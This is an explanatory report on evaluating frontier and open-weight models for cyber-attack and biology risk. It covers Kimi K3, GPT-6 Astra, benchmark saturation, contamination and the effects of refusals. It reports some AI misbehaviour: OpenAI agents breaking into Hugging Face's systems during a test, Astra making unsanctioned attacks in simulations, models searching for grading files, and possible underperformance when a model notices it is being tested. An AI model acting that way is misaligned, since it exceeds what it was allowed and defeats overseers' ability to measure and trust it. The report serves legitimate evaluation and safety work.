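The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it network access. This is a serious finding about a model anyone can download, but it is narrow because the simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack route its designers had deliberately left open.

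For people without special access, the practical gap between Kimi K3 and the American models may be much smaller than the gap in the table. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

The Decoder suggests one reason why Kimi K3 scored poorly on cyber tests relative to its general ability. A US official has accused Moonshot of training the model on answers from Anthropic's models. Those models have safeguards that block advanced cyber attacks, so their answers would contain little about such attacks. The test scores fit this explanation, but they would fit equally well if Moonshot had put less effort into cyber training.

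### An overall score that rests on one test

The institutes also put Kimi K3 on a chart of overall cyber capability. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use pupils' answers to estimate both the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question. In CAISI's version, a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability *a* and the task's difficulty *d*. On the scale of the Kimi K3 chart, this is:

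chance of success = 1/(1 + 10<sup>(*d* − *a*)/400</sup>)

A 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it should solve the same task about 91% of the time.

This allows comparisons between models that took different tests, but each estimate reflects only the kinds of work its tests covered. The estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K3 came from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' estimates drew on more tasks and more kinds of cyber work. The institutes ran only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, so they gave its estimate a wider margin of error.

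A wider margin solves only part of the problem, because the formula assumes that a model with higher ability has a better chance on every task. It therefore treats reversals like the one between Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss as noise. If those reversals reflect real differences in the models' strengths, Kimi K3's ExploitBench score could be a poor guide to how well it attacks websites or networks.

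CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind gave equal weight to five fields, so cyber accounted for only a fifth of it. In cyber, V4 Pro, DeepSeek's largest model, had the same estimated score (32%) as GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model.

### How many months behind are open-weight models?

AISI made a separate estimate for cyber alone in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with the older closed models that performed most like them. It concluded that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

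The four-to-seven-month range comes from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, which each model could attempt five times. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest cyber models even when new. V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on a long attack, compared with about five months on short tasks.

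Clark, in *Import AI 465*, takes the larger gap on long attacks as a sign that open-weight models generalise less well than their scores on short tasks suggest. AISI is more cautious because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and could not tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. Better software around the model might help it keep track of the plan, but not make up for a missing skill.

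The estimate from the short tasks is also limited because only eight of the 70 were at the expert level, so they test routine skills more than rare ones. AISI made no special effort to elicit the best performance from the open-weight models, and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them.

AISI's estimate helps defenders judge how long they have before attackers can use today's strongest abilities without safeguards. But it may not hold for long, because it compares open-weight models with the closed models that came before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In April 2026, those two models made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured.

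Kimi K3 appeared about three months after those jumps. It completed the simulated network in one of ten attempts, not far from the two in ten that Digital Watch reports for GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench it had no full successes, while Mythos Preview had 18. Its lag behind GPT-5.5 on the simulated network could be about three months, but its lag behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench was still growing.

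Attackers also care about cost. AISI calculated that a full-length attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4 Pro about 70 times for the cost of one attempt with Opus. Repeated attempts would help only with tasks that V4 Pro can sometimes solve and where failure has few consequences.

### What OpenAI means by High and Critical

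Developers' safety frameworks describe cyber danger by what a model could do in the world, not by its score on a named test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also sufficiently reduce those risks during development, whether or not it plans a release.

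Particle's news summary *OpenAI Flags Rising Cyber Risk in Next Models* describes a High model as one that could produce working attacks on previously unknown flaws or help with stealthy intrusions into companies. Such flaws are called zero-days because the software's makers have had no time to fix them.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for Critical, either of which is enough. The first is that a model can, without human help, find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks that use them. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from beginning to end, given only a general goal.

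Public results already place some open-weight models near OpenAI's lower level, High. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High. Four months later, GLM-5.2 matched it on AISI's short tasks, and Kimi K3 then did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests in the joint assessment. These results don't prove that either open-weight model meets OpenAI's definition of High, since OpenAI can apply safeguards to a model before it is certain of the model's level. But they are a good reason to ask the models' developers, Z.ai and Moonshot, for their own determinations.

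A model can harm a real organisation without reaching Critical. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking ExploitGym, a test of attacks on known flaws. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved, and it had not placed any earlier model at Critical. Simulated networks lack defenders, which limits what tests on them can show, but models can sometimes get past a company's actual defences.

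### Would a public result have placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical?

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this assessment to internal evaluations and experts' judgement. The company confirmed the level on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later.

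OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test, even at the lowest reasoning effort the company tried. OpenAI gave full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts ended in arbitrary code execution, so Astra achieved this at least once on each of the 41 tasks.

That result could not establish the first condition for Critical, which concerns undiscovered flaws in many systems. The model received a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it. All of the flaws were in one program, and the test did not include the rest of the browser. The result could not establish the second condition either, because the model started with a specific flaw rather than only a general goal.

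OpenAI also doubted the score itself because, in one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different known flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a private version with 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's figures for this and the other tests, alongside those for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model at the High level.

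| Test | GPT-6 Astra (Critical) | GPT-5.6 Sol (High) |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench with newer flaws (private) | 39.0% | 11.5% |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | 88.0% | 55.9% |

SEC-bench Pro tests whether a model can find flaws in browser engines, and SRE-Bench tests whether it can work out how a program functions without its source code. Astra did better than Sol on every test, but no test shows where High ends and Critical begins. An outsider could have concluded from these scores that Astra was the more capable attacker, but would have needed a reason to draw the line above 78.5% on ExploitBench, or above 30.3% on ExploitGym, to conclude that it was at Critical. OpenAI's definition does not give such a reason.

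The private version came closer because Astra, while working on the supplied flaws, found two zero-days and used them in its attacks. This was direct evidence of the ability in OpenAI's first condition, but someone had to read what the model did to notice it, since a percentage score would have recorded only that the attack worked.

The strongest evidence came from trials that OpenAI's experts supervised without giving Astra any ideas. They gave it a goal, the source code and standard tools, and let it use up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that the copy used in the trial lacked some of the normal protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In a separate trial, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a well-protected operating system in less than 12 hours.

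These trials match the definition's wording much better than any benchmark does, but they cover only two systems, so OpenAI had to judge that the ability would extend to "many". For security, the company sensibly withheld the products' names and the details of the attacks while the makers fixed the flaws. As a result, outsiders cannot check that judgement and have to trust OpenAI on the most important evidence.

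Results from Irregular, an outside firm, were less clear. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests against current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system, but neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The successful browser attack, for example, was on a version with an important protective layer switched off.

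Irregular's tests also included avoiding detection, which public simulations such as The Last Ones leave out. Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%, so the large improvement in finding and exploiting flaws did not extend to avoiding detection. Someone who had only Irregular's results could reasonably have placed Astra below Critical or called the evidence inconclusive.

Outsiders would have struggled to produce even the public scores, because OpenAI got its published results using the access it gives approved security specialists, and the ordinary product restricts advanced cyber work. AISI reported at the end of September that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Critical level, however, concerns what the model is able to do, not what it does without being asked.

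Public tests are more useful for arguing that a model is below Critical. ExploitBench gives a model the flaw and the fix, which makes the task easier than finding a zero-day. Kimi K3 had this help and still could not take control in any of 41 tasks, so it is unlikely to do so in many well-protected systems without that help. The argument is weaker if the testers did not get the model's best performance, or if the model is better at attacking other kinds of software. It does not apply to the High level, because an attacker can do a great deal of damage to organisations whose systems are easier to break into than Chrome.

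## What does a score mean once models beat the experts?

Once nearly every model beats the experts on a test, a high score does little to distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. A low score is still fairly good evidence that a model is harmless, provided the score reflects the model's full ability. The ExploitBench results for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 fit this pattern. Researchers often call a test "saturated" when most models beat the experts on it, but they use the word for several conditions, and a test can meet one without meeting the others.

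### Three meanings of "saturated"

In its 2025 model card for Claude 4, Anthropic wrote that VCT was saturated because the model had passed the experts' score. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the highest score at the time, from OpenAI's o3, was only 43.8%. Anthropic used "saturated" to mean that scores were above the experts', while Ho and Berg took it to mean that scores were near the maximum. Other researchers call a test saturated when the leading models' scores are too close together to rank them.

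*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a test saturated only if the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the maximum the test allows. If the models cluster well below that maximum, the test has "stagnated" instead. The definition leaves out human scores because a test can still distinguish between models long after they have all outscored the experts.

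The table applies the three meanings to WMDP, ProtocolQA and VCT. The July 2025 scores, from Shanghai AI Lab, are now outdated. The 2026 scores for WMDP come from the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, and those for VCT come from SecureBio and the *Beam Model Technical Report*. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) gives scores for ProtocolQA2, a harder successor to ProtocolQA.

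| Test | Scores near the maximum? | Scores above the experts? | Leaders too close to rank? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | Probably: o4-mini had 87.7% in July 2025 | Yes: all 18 models in July 2025, against 60.5% | Yes: 86.4% and 86.3% for the top two of four models in 2026 |
| ProtocolQA | No: the best score was 76.9% in July 2025 | Not in July 2025: the experts had 79.0% | On ProtocolQA2, yes: 63.2%, 62.0% and 59.0% in June 2026 |
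| VCT | No: GPT-5.5 had 52.0% in April 2026 | Yes: GPT-5.5 beat every expert tested | Partly: 56.4% and 55.5% for the top two open-weight models on text-only questions in 2026 |

WMDP biology comes closest to fitting all three descriptions. Its top two models in 2026, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.1 points apart, which is about one question out of 1,273. A weaker model can still be distinguished on the test, since Code World Model scored 78.1%, well outside the margins of error.

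People use the word "saturated" loosely. In June 2025, Ho and Berg described LAB-Bench as largely saturated, but a month later none of the models in the Shanghai comparison beat the experts on ProtocolQA, which is part of LAB-Bench.

SecureBio often reports VCT results as the percentage of experts that a model outperforms. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to reach 100% and GPT-5.5 was the second, so a better model could not score higher on this measure. But GPT-5.5 got nearly half the questions wrong, so the percentage of correct answers can still rise a lot as models improve.

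HPCT, the test on dangerous pathogens, is a good example of bunching below the maximum, because the five leading open-weight models all scored between 60% and 61%. Akhtar and colleagues measure bunching by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap. If the result is *R*, their index is:

index = e<sup>−*R*²</sup>

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with chance variation, and close to 0 when the gap is large. It is above 0.99 for the open-weight scores on HPCT. These models' scores have probably stagnated below the test's maximum, since GPT-5.5 had already scored 64.7% on an earlier release.

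This index's saturation labels depend heavily on the number of questions used to calculate the standard error. To stop very large tests from dominating their results, Akhtar and colleagues calculate it as if a test had only the square root of its real number of questions. On MBCT, where the best open-weight model led the fifth by about seven points, the index is 0.86 by their method (high saturation) but about 0.11 if all 200 questions count (low saturation). When they counted every question in each of their 60 tests, only 18% of the tests kept the same label, although their order changed little. The index is therefore better for comparing tests than for declaring one saturated.

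### Why the maximum may be below 100%

Mistakes in the answer key lower a perfect test-taker's score. Suppose the key to a 100-question baking quiz is wrong for six questions. Someone who answered every question correctly would score 94%, so a model with 92% would have almost no room to improve. A model with 97% would have matched at least three wrong answers, which would be a reason to suspect it had seen the key.

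Such mistakes can be common. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked 5,700 questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style test of 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.5% of all MMLU questions contain errors. Of the virology questions they analysed, 57% contained errors, so a modest score on that part of MMLU could reflect errors in the test more than the model's knowledge of viruses.

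o4-mini's 87.7% on WMDP biology would be about 89% of the attainable score if 2% of the answers in the key were wrong, and 97% if 10% were wrong. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) tested a model that picks answers without writing any text. The model scored 85.2% overall, and it was wrong on 3.9% of the questions where it gave one option a probability of at least 90%. Some of those errors may be mistakes in the answer key, so it would be sensible for experts to recheck those questions first.

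Exact-match scoring makes small mistakes in the key more damaging, because one wrongly marked statement spoils the whole question. If each statement has an independent chance *e* of being wrongly marked, a perfect test-taker's expected score on questions with *k* statements is:

maximum = (1 − *e*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With 2% of statements wrongly marked and seven statements per question, the maximum is 87%.

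Ho and Berg rejected the idea that 43.8% might be close to the maximum score on VCT because it would mean faults in about half the questions, which they found implausible after so much expert review. But if questions averaged seven statements, the same maximum would require only about 11% of statements to be wrong. That is still a lot, but less far-fetched, especially as Ho and Berg also note that some questions reach the limits of expert consensus. GPT-5.5 has since scored 52.0% on the 322-question test, which shows they were right that 43.8% was not the maximum.

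### Why low scores are more informative than high ones

An invented example shows why Ho and Berg find low scores reassuring and high ones ambiguous. Suppose 20% of models are dangerous and 98% of those pass some threshold score. At first, only 10% of harmless models also pass. Later, as models become more knowledgeable, 90% of harmless models pass.

| Of 1,000 models | When 10% of harmless models pass | When 90% of harmless models pass |
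|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 196 | 196 |
| Harmless models that pass | 80 | 720 |
| Dangerous models that fail | 4 | 4 |
| Harmless models that fail | 720 | 80 |
| Chance that a model that passes is dangerous | 196/276 = 71% | 196/916 = 21% |
| Chance that a model that fails is dangerous | 4/724 = 0.6% | 4/84 = 5% |

In the earlier period, a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 71%. In the later period, a pass raises it only from 20% to 21%, so learning that a model passed should barely change anyone's estimate. The lower figure does not mean that models have become safer. If half of the later models were dangerous, a pass would raise the chance only from 50% to 52%.

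A fail is reassuring in both periods, but less so in the later one. Fails also become much rarer, dropping from 724 of the 1,000 models to 84. A saturated test can still clear a small model, such as one built for phones, but it will rarely clear a leading one. Ho and Berg think this asymmetry is probably part of why Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

Raising the bar makes a pass more informative but a fail less reassuring. Suppose that with a higher bar, 10% of harmless models and only 60% of dangerous ones pass. A model that passes would then have a 60% chance of being dangerous, and one that fails would have a 10% chance, twice what it was with the lower bar. The right bar depends on whether it is worse to miss a dangerous model or to restrict a harmless one.

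A failing score is reassuring almost entirely because of the assumption that dangerous models nearly always pass. If refusals or poor test settings cut their pass rate from 98% to 70%, 60 dangerous models would fail alongside the 80 harmless ones. A model that failed would then have a 43% chance of being dangerous, more than double the chance before the test. This could happen in practice. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of HPCT but did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered.

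### Why the expert score is not a threshold

The experts' score is a tempting threshold for danger because there is often no other number to use. As of June 2025, none of the biology evaluations from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta came with a clear statement of what result would indicate danger, according to Ho and Berg.

Models have also been outscoring experts for some time without a matching series of risk announcements. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first outscored experts on the institute's private open-ended biology questions in early 2024. They overtook experts at troubleshooting laboratory work in mid-2024, and at troubleshooting from images in mid-2025. By late 2025, every leading model the institute tested was better than the experts at written troubleshooting.

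How well experts score depends partly on how hard the writers made the questions. The institute designed its tests to be difficult, and people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on biology and 48% on chemistry. It reports that the best model did 60% better than the biology experts. That works out to about 61% correct, which is impressive but sounds less like complete mastery.

Expert scores also depend on the answer format. Experts average 79% on the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA. OpenAI rewrote the questions so that people had to supply their own answers, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) gives an expert reference of 54% for OpenAI's version. That reference is 25 points lower than the multiple-choice average, even though it represents an expert at the 80th percentile.

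Experts also take these tests under conditions that differ from their jobs, such as the time limits and programming in the ABC-Bench study. For some of its comparisons, the UK AI Security Institute counted four or more years in biosecurity policy as equivalent to a doctorate, though people with that background may rarely work in a laboratory. These objections do not apply equally to every test. The virologists who took VCT answered questions in their own specialities, so unfamiliar subjects cannot explain their low average.

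Comparing a model with the best expert instead of the average one sets a stricter bar, but that bar depends on how many experts took part and how many questions each answered. GPT-5.5 beat every expert on WCB, the test of rare knowledge, except one who had answered only two questions. With two questions, a person can score only 0%, 50% or 100%, so luck could easily explain that exception.

Developers' lower thresholds concern what a person with modest training can do with a model, which even an ideal expert score would not measure. A model well below the expert score might give that person useful help if it can solve the simple problems beginners have. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that even a model far above the score might help them little.

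The institute's image test comes closer to measuring how much a model would help a beginner. Its writers started from problems that a beginner would face when following a procedure, such as contamination or an unclear instrument reading, and phrased the questions as a beginner might. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on its three tasks. If a model scores higher, that shows a beginner could get better advice from it than from a specialist, at least on those problems. It does not show whether better advice would lead to a successful experiment.

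### What harder and newer tests restore

Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 tests they studied. Larger tests were less saturated. So were tests written by experts, although differences in age complicate that comparison. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 tests were private, so this is weak evidence against secrecy. Open-ended questions took no longer to saturate than multiple-choice ones.

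Harder questions give leading models room to improve again. After models had come close to the maximum score or passed humans on parts of LAB-Bench, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) built a successor, *LABBench2*, with more than 1,900 tasks. For ProtocolQA2, one part of it, specialists planted errors in longer and more complex procedures, some of them unpublished. The model has to name the one error that explains a bad result, without a list of options. Models scored 26 to 46 points lower across LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench.

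That range also makes old and new scores harder to compare. Laurent and colleagues ran the same models on both collections, which is the right way to connect them, but no single number converts an old score into a new one. ProtocolQA2 also has only 125 questions. By June 2026 its top two systems were 1.2 points apart, or less than two questions, so the test again left room for improvement but did not produce a clear ranking.

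*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) notes that several groups have written tests of the same skill, such as BioLP-bench and OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench. More tests give a fuller picture of any one model. But if each developer reports a different test, outsiders lose the direct comparisons that made public tests useful.

Questions that require **rare expert knowledge** leave even more room for scores to rise. On WCB, GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%, while the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% on the questions it did not refuse. No model in SecureBio's comparison was near the maximum. However, such questions shift the test towards how a model could help an experienced scientist, so a WCB score cannot simply replace a VCT score in an argument about beginners. Mistakes in the answer key are also harder to find because few people are qualified to check it. Models retired before the test existed will never have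 a score on it.

**Agentic tasks** show a gap between what models know and what they can do. As late as October 2025, models that had long outscored biologists on written questions struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from beginning to end. The UK AI Security Institute found that they could fetch the right sequences but sometimes joined them in the wrong order.

This advantage may not last. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, 11 of the 13 open-weight models solved all ten sequences in ABC-Bench's Fragment Design task at least once in three attempts. Agentic scores also depend on the tools and time a model gets, so they cannot extend a series of question-and-answer scores. Models may also refuse more often when a task asks them to act. GPT-5.5 refused nothing on VCT but fully or partly refused 23% of the attempts at Screening Evasion. SecureBio could draw few conclusions about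 ability from its ABLE tasks because models refused so often.

Repeated revision lets test writers fix bad questions, remove easy ones and add new material, but it can also make score comparisons misleading. GLM-5.2's 56.4% on VCT isn't directly comparable to GPT-5.5's 52.0%, because GLM-5.2 took only the text questions of the revised test, while GPT-5.5 took the whole original.

Testers can restore the connection between scores on different versions of a test by running older models on each new version. Open-weight models are especially useful for this because anyone can keep a copy, while a company can withdraw a closed model at any time. Testers can also keep a block of questions the same in every version, as some school examinations do, and compare models on that block. But these questions would be the oldest in the test, and so the most likely to be in a model's training data.

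## How far can contamination, refusals and test settings distort a score?

A score on a public test can be wrong by tens of percentage points. A filter that blocks questions can make a knowledgeable model look harmless. In one 2026 audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 26% on WMDP's biology questions when blocked questions counted as errors and 65% when they didn't. Badly written answer options can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Three other models picked the right answer to at least half of the same questions when they saw only the options.

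### Questions in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers train models on text copied from the web, which may include a test's download page, papers that quote examples and forum posts that discuss the answers. Restricted questions can leak too, because an evaluator who tests a model on a company's servers sends the company every question, and the company could keep them. Evaluators can avoid this by running an open-weight model on their own computers.

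Suppose a model knows enough about baking to answer half the questions on a 200-question test, and has also memorised the answers to 40 of the 200. It would get those 40 right and about half of the other 160, so it would score about 60% instead of 50% without being any more useful to someone baking bread.

A tester with access to the training data can search it for the wording of the questions, but may miss translations and paraphrases. Most developers keep their data private, so outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in the model's answers. They can check whether the model completes a question word for word from its opening phrase, or whether its score drops when they reword the questions or reorder the options.

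Comparing a model's scores on published and unpublished questions gives better evidence of contamination. In 2024, two models each scored about the same on WMDP's public biology questions as on the 122 withheld ones, so a much higher public score for a newer model would point to contamination. But the withheld set is small, so if a model's real level was about 85%, memorised answers would have to add about seven points to its public score before the gap could be distinguished from chance.

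It is unclear how much of WMDP, LAB-Bench or VCT particular models have memorised, because a high score looks the same with or without memorisation. WMDP has been public since March 2024 and anyone can download LAB-Bench's ProtocolQA, but SecureBio shares VCT only on request. Even so, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all used versions of VCT by mid-2025, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). Models finished before the July 2026 revision cannot have trained on questions first written for it.

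Developers can reduce contamination by finding test questions in the training data and deleting them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists this step. It also says that Reflection removed duplicate and near-duplicate passages from Beam's training data to limit memorisation, but this can leave one copy of a test question in place. Outsiders cannot check either step without the data.

The distortion from contamination could be large. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on OpenAI's version with newer flaws. Contamination may explain part of that gap, though the newer flaws could also be harder to exploit.

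### Options that give away the answer

A model can also pick the right option without knowing the subject. Suppose a question asks why bakers cut the top of a loaf, and the options are "to save flour", "to cool the oven", "to add salt" and "to control where the crust splits as gas expands inside the loaf". Many people would choose the last option without seeing the question because it is much more detailed than the others.

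WMDP contains many clues that let a model guess the right answer without knowing the subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) looked for them in *Deep Ignorance* because they were testing whether removing hazardous biology from training data would leave a model ignorant of it. They found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing.

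When given WMDP's answer options without the questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Contamination is unlikely to explain the highest score, because Meta reports that Llama 3.3's knowledge cutoff is December 2023, three months before WMDP's release.

The three models had 405 correct answers in common. If each model's successes had been unrelated to the others', they would have shared only about 179, so the models were probably using many of the same clues. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions, which left a filtered set of 868 out of 1,273.

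Removing the guessable questions lowers a weak model's score much more than a strong model's. A small model that the researchers trained on unfiltered data scored 52.8% on the full question set but 43.2% on the filtered one. Agarwal measured 88.9% for Kimi K3 on the full set. Even if Kimi K3 answered all 405 guessable questions correctly, it must have answered about 84% of the rest correctly. Guessable questions therefore cannot explain why leading models score so far above WMDP's experts.

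The filtered set is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. A model given only the answer options can rule out those that misstate biology, so filtering probably removed some questions that test knowledge. Some remaining questions may contain clues, because a question was kept if even one of the three models chose a wrong answer.

Practice with multiple-choice questions had less effect. O'Brien and colleagues further trained two of their models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after filtering out those that might teach hazardous biology. Both models gained about two points on the filtered set. Their earlier training had already included many questions in this format, so a model without that training might gain more.

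### Refusals and filters

Refusals usually lower scores. On HPCT, SecureBio's test on dangerous pathogens, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. If refusals count as errors, Claude Opus 4 cannot score more than 10%. Such a score may describe what an ordinary user would get from the model, but it understates the model's ability, because someone who found a way around the refusals could still use the rest of its knowledge.

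Leaving out the refused questions can instead inflate a score if those questions are harder than the rest. Suppose two chatbots have the same knowledge of cooking, and each would get 80% of 50 baking questions and 40% of 50 knife-sharpening questions right. One answers everything and scores 60%. The other refuses the knife questions, so it scores 40% if refusals count as errors and 80% if they are left out.

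SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5 on the HPCT questions that Claude Opus 4 answered, but those were less than a tenth of the test and may have been easier than the rest. GPT-5.4 also scored higher than GPT-5.5 after the correction, and that result is more informative because GPT-5.4 answered 65% of the test. Scoring each pair of models only on the questions both answered would be fairer, although it would not show how the refusing model would have done on the questions it refused.

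The company that hosts a model sometimes blocks a question before the model can answer. In Agarwal's audit, 93.1% of the WMDP biology questions got empty responses when Kimi K3 ran behind Moonshot's content filter. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a filter blocked 757 of the 1,273 questions, and the model got about 336 of the other 516 right. Its score is about 65% if the blocked questions are excluded and about 26% if they are counted as wrong.

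| Treatment of the 757 blocked questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6's score |
|---|---|
| Count them all as wrong | 26.4% |
| Leave them out | 65.1% |
| Count them all as right | 85.9% |

The 26.4% score is barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so a reader who didn't know about the filter might conclude that the model knew almost no relevant biology. Without the filter, it could have scored anything from 26% to 86%. Agarwal's 95% interval for the middle figure, 62.4% to 67.7%, is too narrow because its width fits a sample of all 1,273 questions. For the 516 questions that weren't blocked, it should run from about 61% to 69%, and even that range doesn't cover the blocked ones.

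Outsiders can also lose access to a model by testing it. OpenAI revoked the access key Agarwal was using, citing prohibited biological use, after the audit used it to send WMDP questions. The audit found no sign that the revocation had affected its results, but another tester might lose access partway through a test.

Refusals can be hard to classify. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes produced a refusal statement and then submitted a partly correct answer. On one ABLE protein-design task, every run included a refusal statement, but the model still scored above zero. SecureBio's corrected ABLE scores exclude all such attempts, so the correction removes evidence of the model's ability.

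A model may also perform worse than it can because it recognises that it is being tested. Charnock and colleagues note that seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning can help evaluators distinguish apparent underperformance from a real limit in its ability.

### Test settings

The score also depends on how much effort a tester puts into elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and other settings used to bring out what a model can do. In the Shanghai comparison, for example, reasoning helped far more on ProtocolQA than on WMDP biology. The length limit also matters. Reflection gave no credit to models that reached it before answering, so a model that reasons at great length might score higher if the limit were raised.

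A tool such as web search can raise a model's score by helping it solve a problem or by leading it to a published answer. In Reflection's agentic tests, Beam and Inkling 1T searched the test environment for files that could reveal how the software would grade them. They found nothing useful, but if the environment had contained an answer file, their scores could have measured their ability to find it.

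The answer format can hide differences between models. OpenAI reported that its o3 and o1 models both scored 59% on a version of VCT with a single correct option per question. Reed and colleagues point out that when SecureBio used its recommended exact-match format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden this nine-point gap because both models were near the highest score it allowed. OpenAI's early version also had slightly different questions, so the drop from 59% to 44% is not purely an effect of the format.

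Mixing formats can also make a model look better relative to people. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, they had to put the model's VCT score in the single-answer format next to an expert score from the harder format. They note the mismatch, but a reader who looked only at the chart's bars would miss it.

WMDP and Reflection took the model's most probable answer letter instead of a written answer. This method prevents refusals but also rules out reasoning. Outsiders may be unable to use it because it requires access to the model's probabilities, which Charnock and colleagues class as deeper access than asking questions and reading the answers.

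O'Brien and colleagues also tried hiding the options. They measured the probability the model assigned to each complete answer, adjusted for length, and chose the most probable one. They used 1,076 of the WMDP biology questions, because others make sense only with the options visible ("both A and C", for example). The models they had trained without hazardous biology got about a third of the filtered multiple-choice set right, but did no better than chance with the options hidden. The two sets of questions differ, but the results suggest that part of the multiple-choice score came from comparing options rather than knowing the answer.

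### Two scores of 52%

GPT-5.5 and Beam both scored 52% on VCT, but the scores measure different things.

| | GPT-5.5 | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Version of VCT | Original | Revision of July 2026 |
| Questions used | All 322 | The 107 without images, out of 279 |
| Runs | At least 10 | 3 |
| Refusals | None | Counted as errors, number not reported |
| Expert reference score | 22.1% | 21.1% |
| 95% margin from the choice of questions | ±5.5 points | ±9.5 points |

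The images are probably the most important difference, since Beam's score leaves out interpreting results by eye. A model that got 52% on the 107 text questions would score about 45% on the whole revised test if it got 40% on the 172 questions with images, and about 57% if it got 60% on them. The two expert scores are close, which suggests that the text questions are about as hard for people as the full test, but they could be easier for a model that reads text better than pictures.

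Provider filters also affect comparisons like this. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biology filter switched off, but its refusal figures for GPT-5.4 included the effect of such filters, so it drew no conclusion about which model would refuse more reliably in public use. Because the filter was off, GPT-5.5's 52% is a better guide to the model's ability than to what an ordinary customer would get from it.

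### How uncertain is a score?

The margins in the table are 1.96 times the standard error from the choice of questions. For Beam, that is 9.5 percentage points either way, so it could plausibly have scored from about 43% to 61% on a different 107 questions of the same kind.

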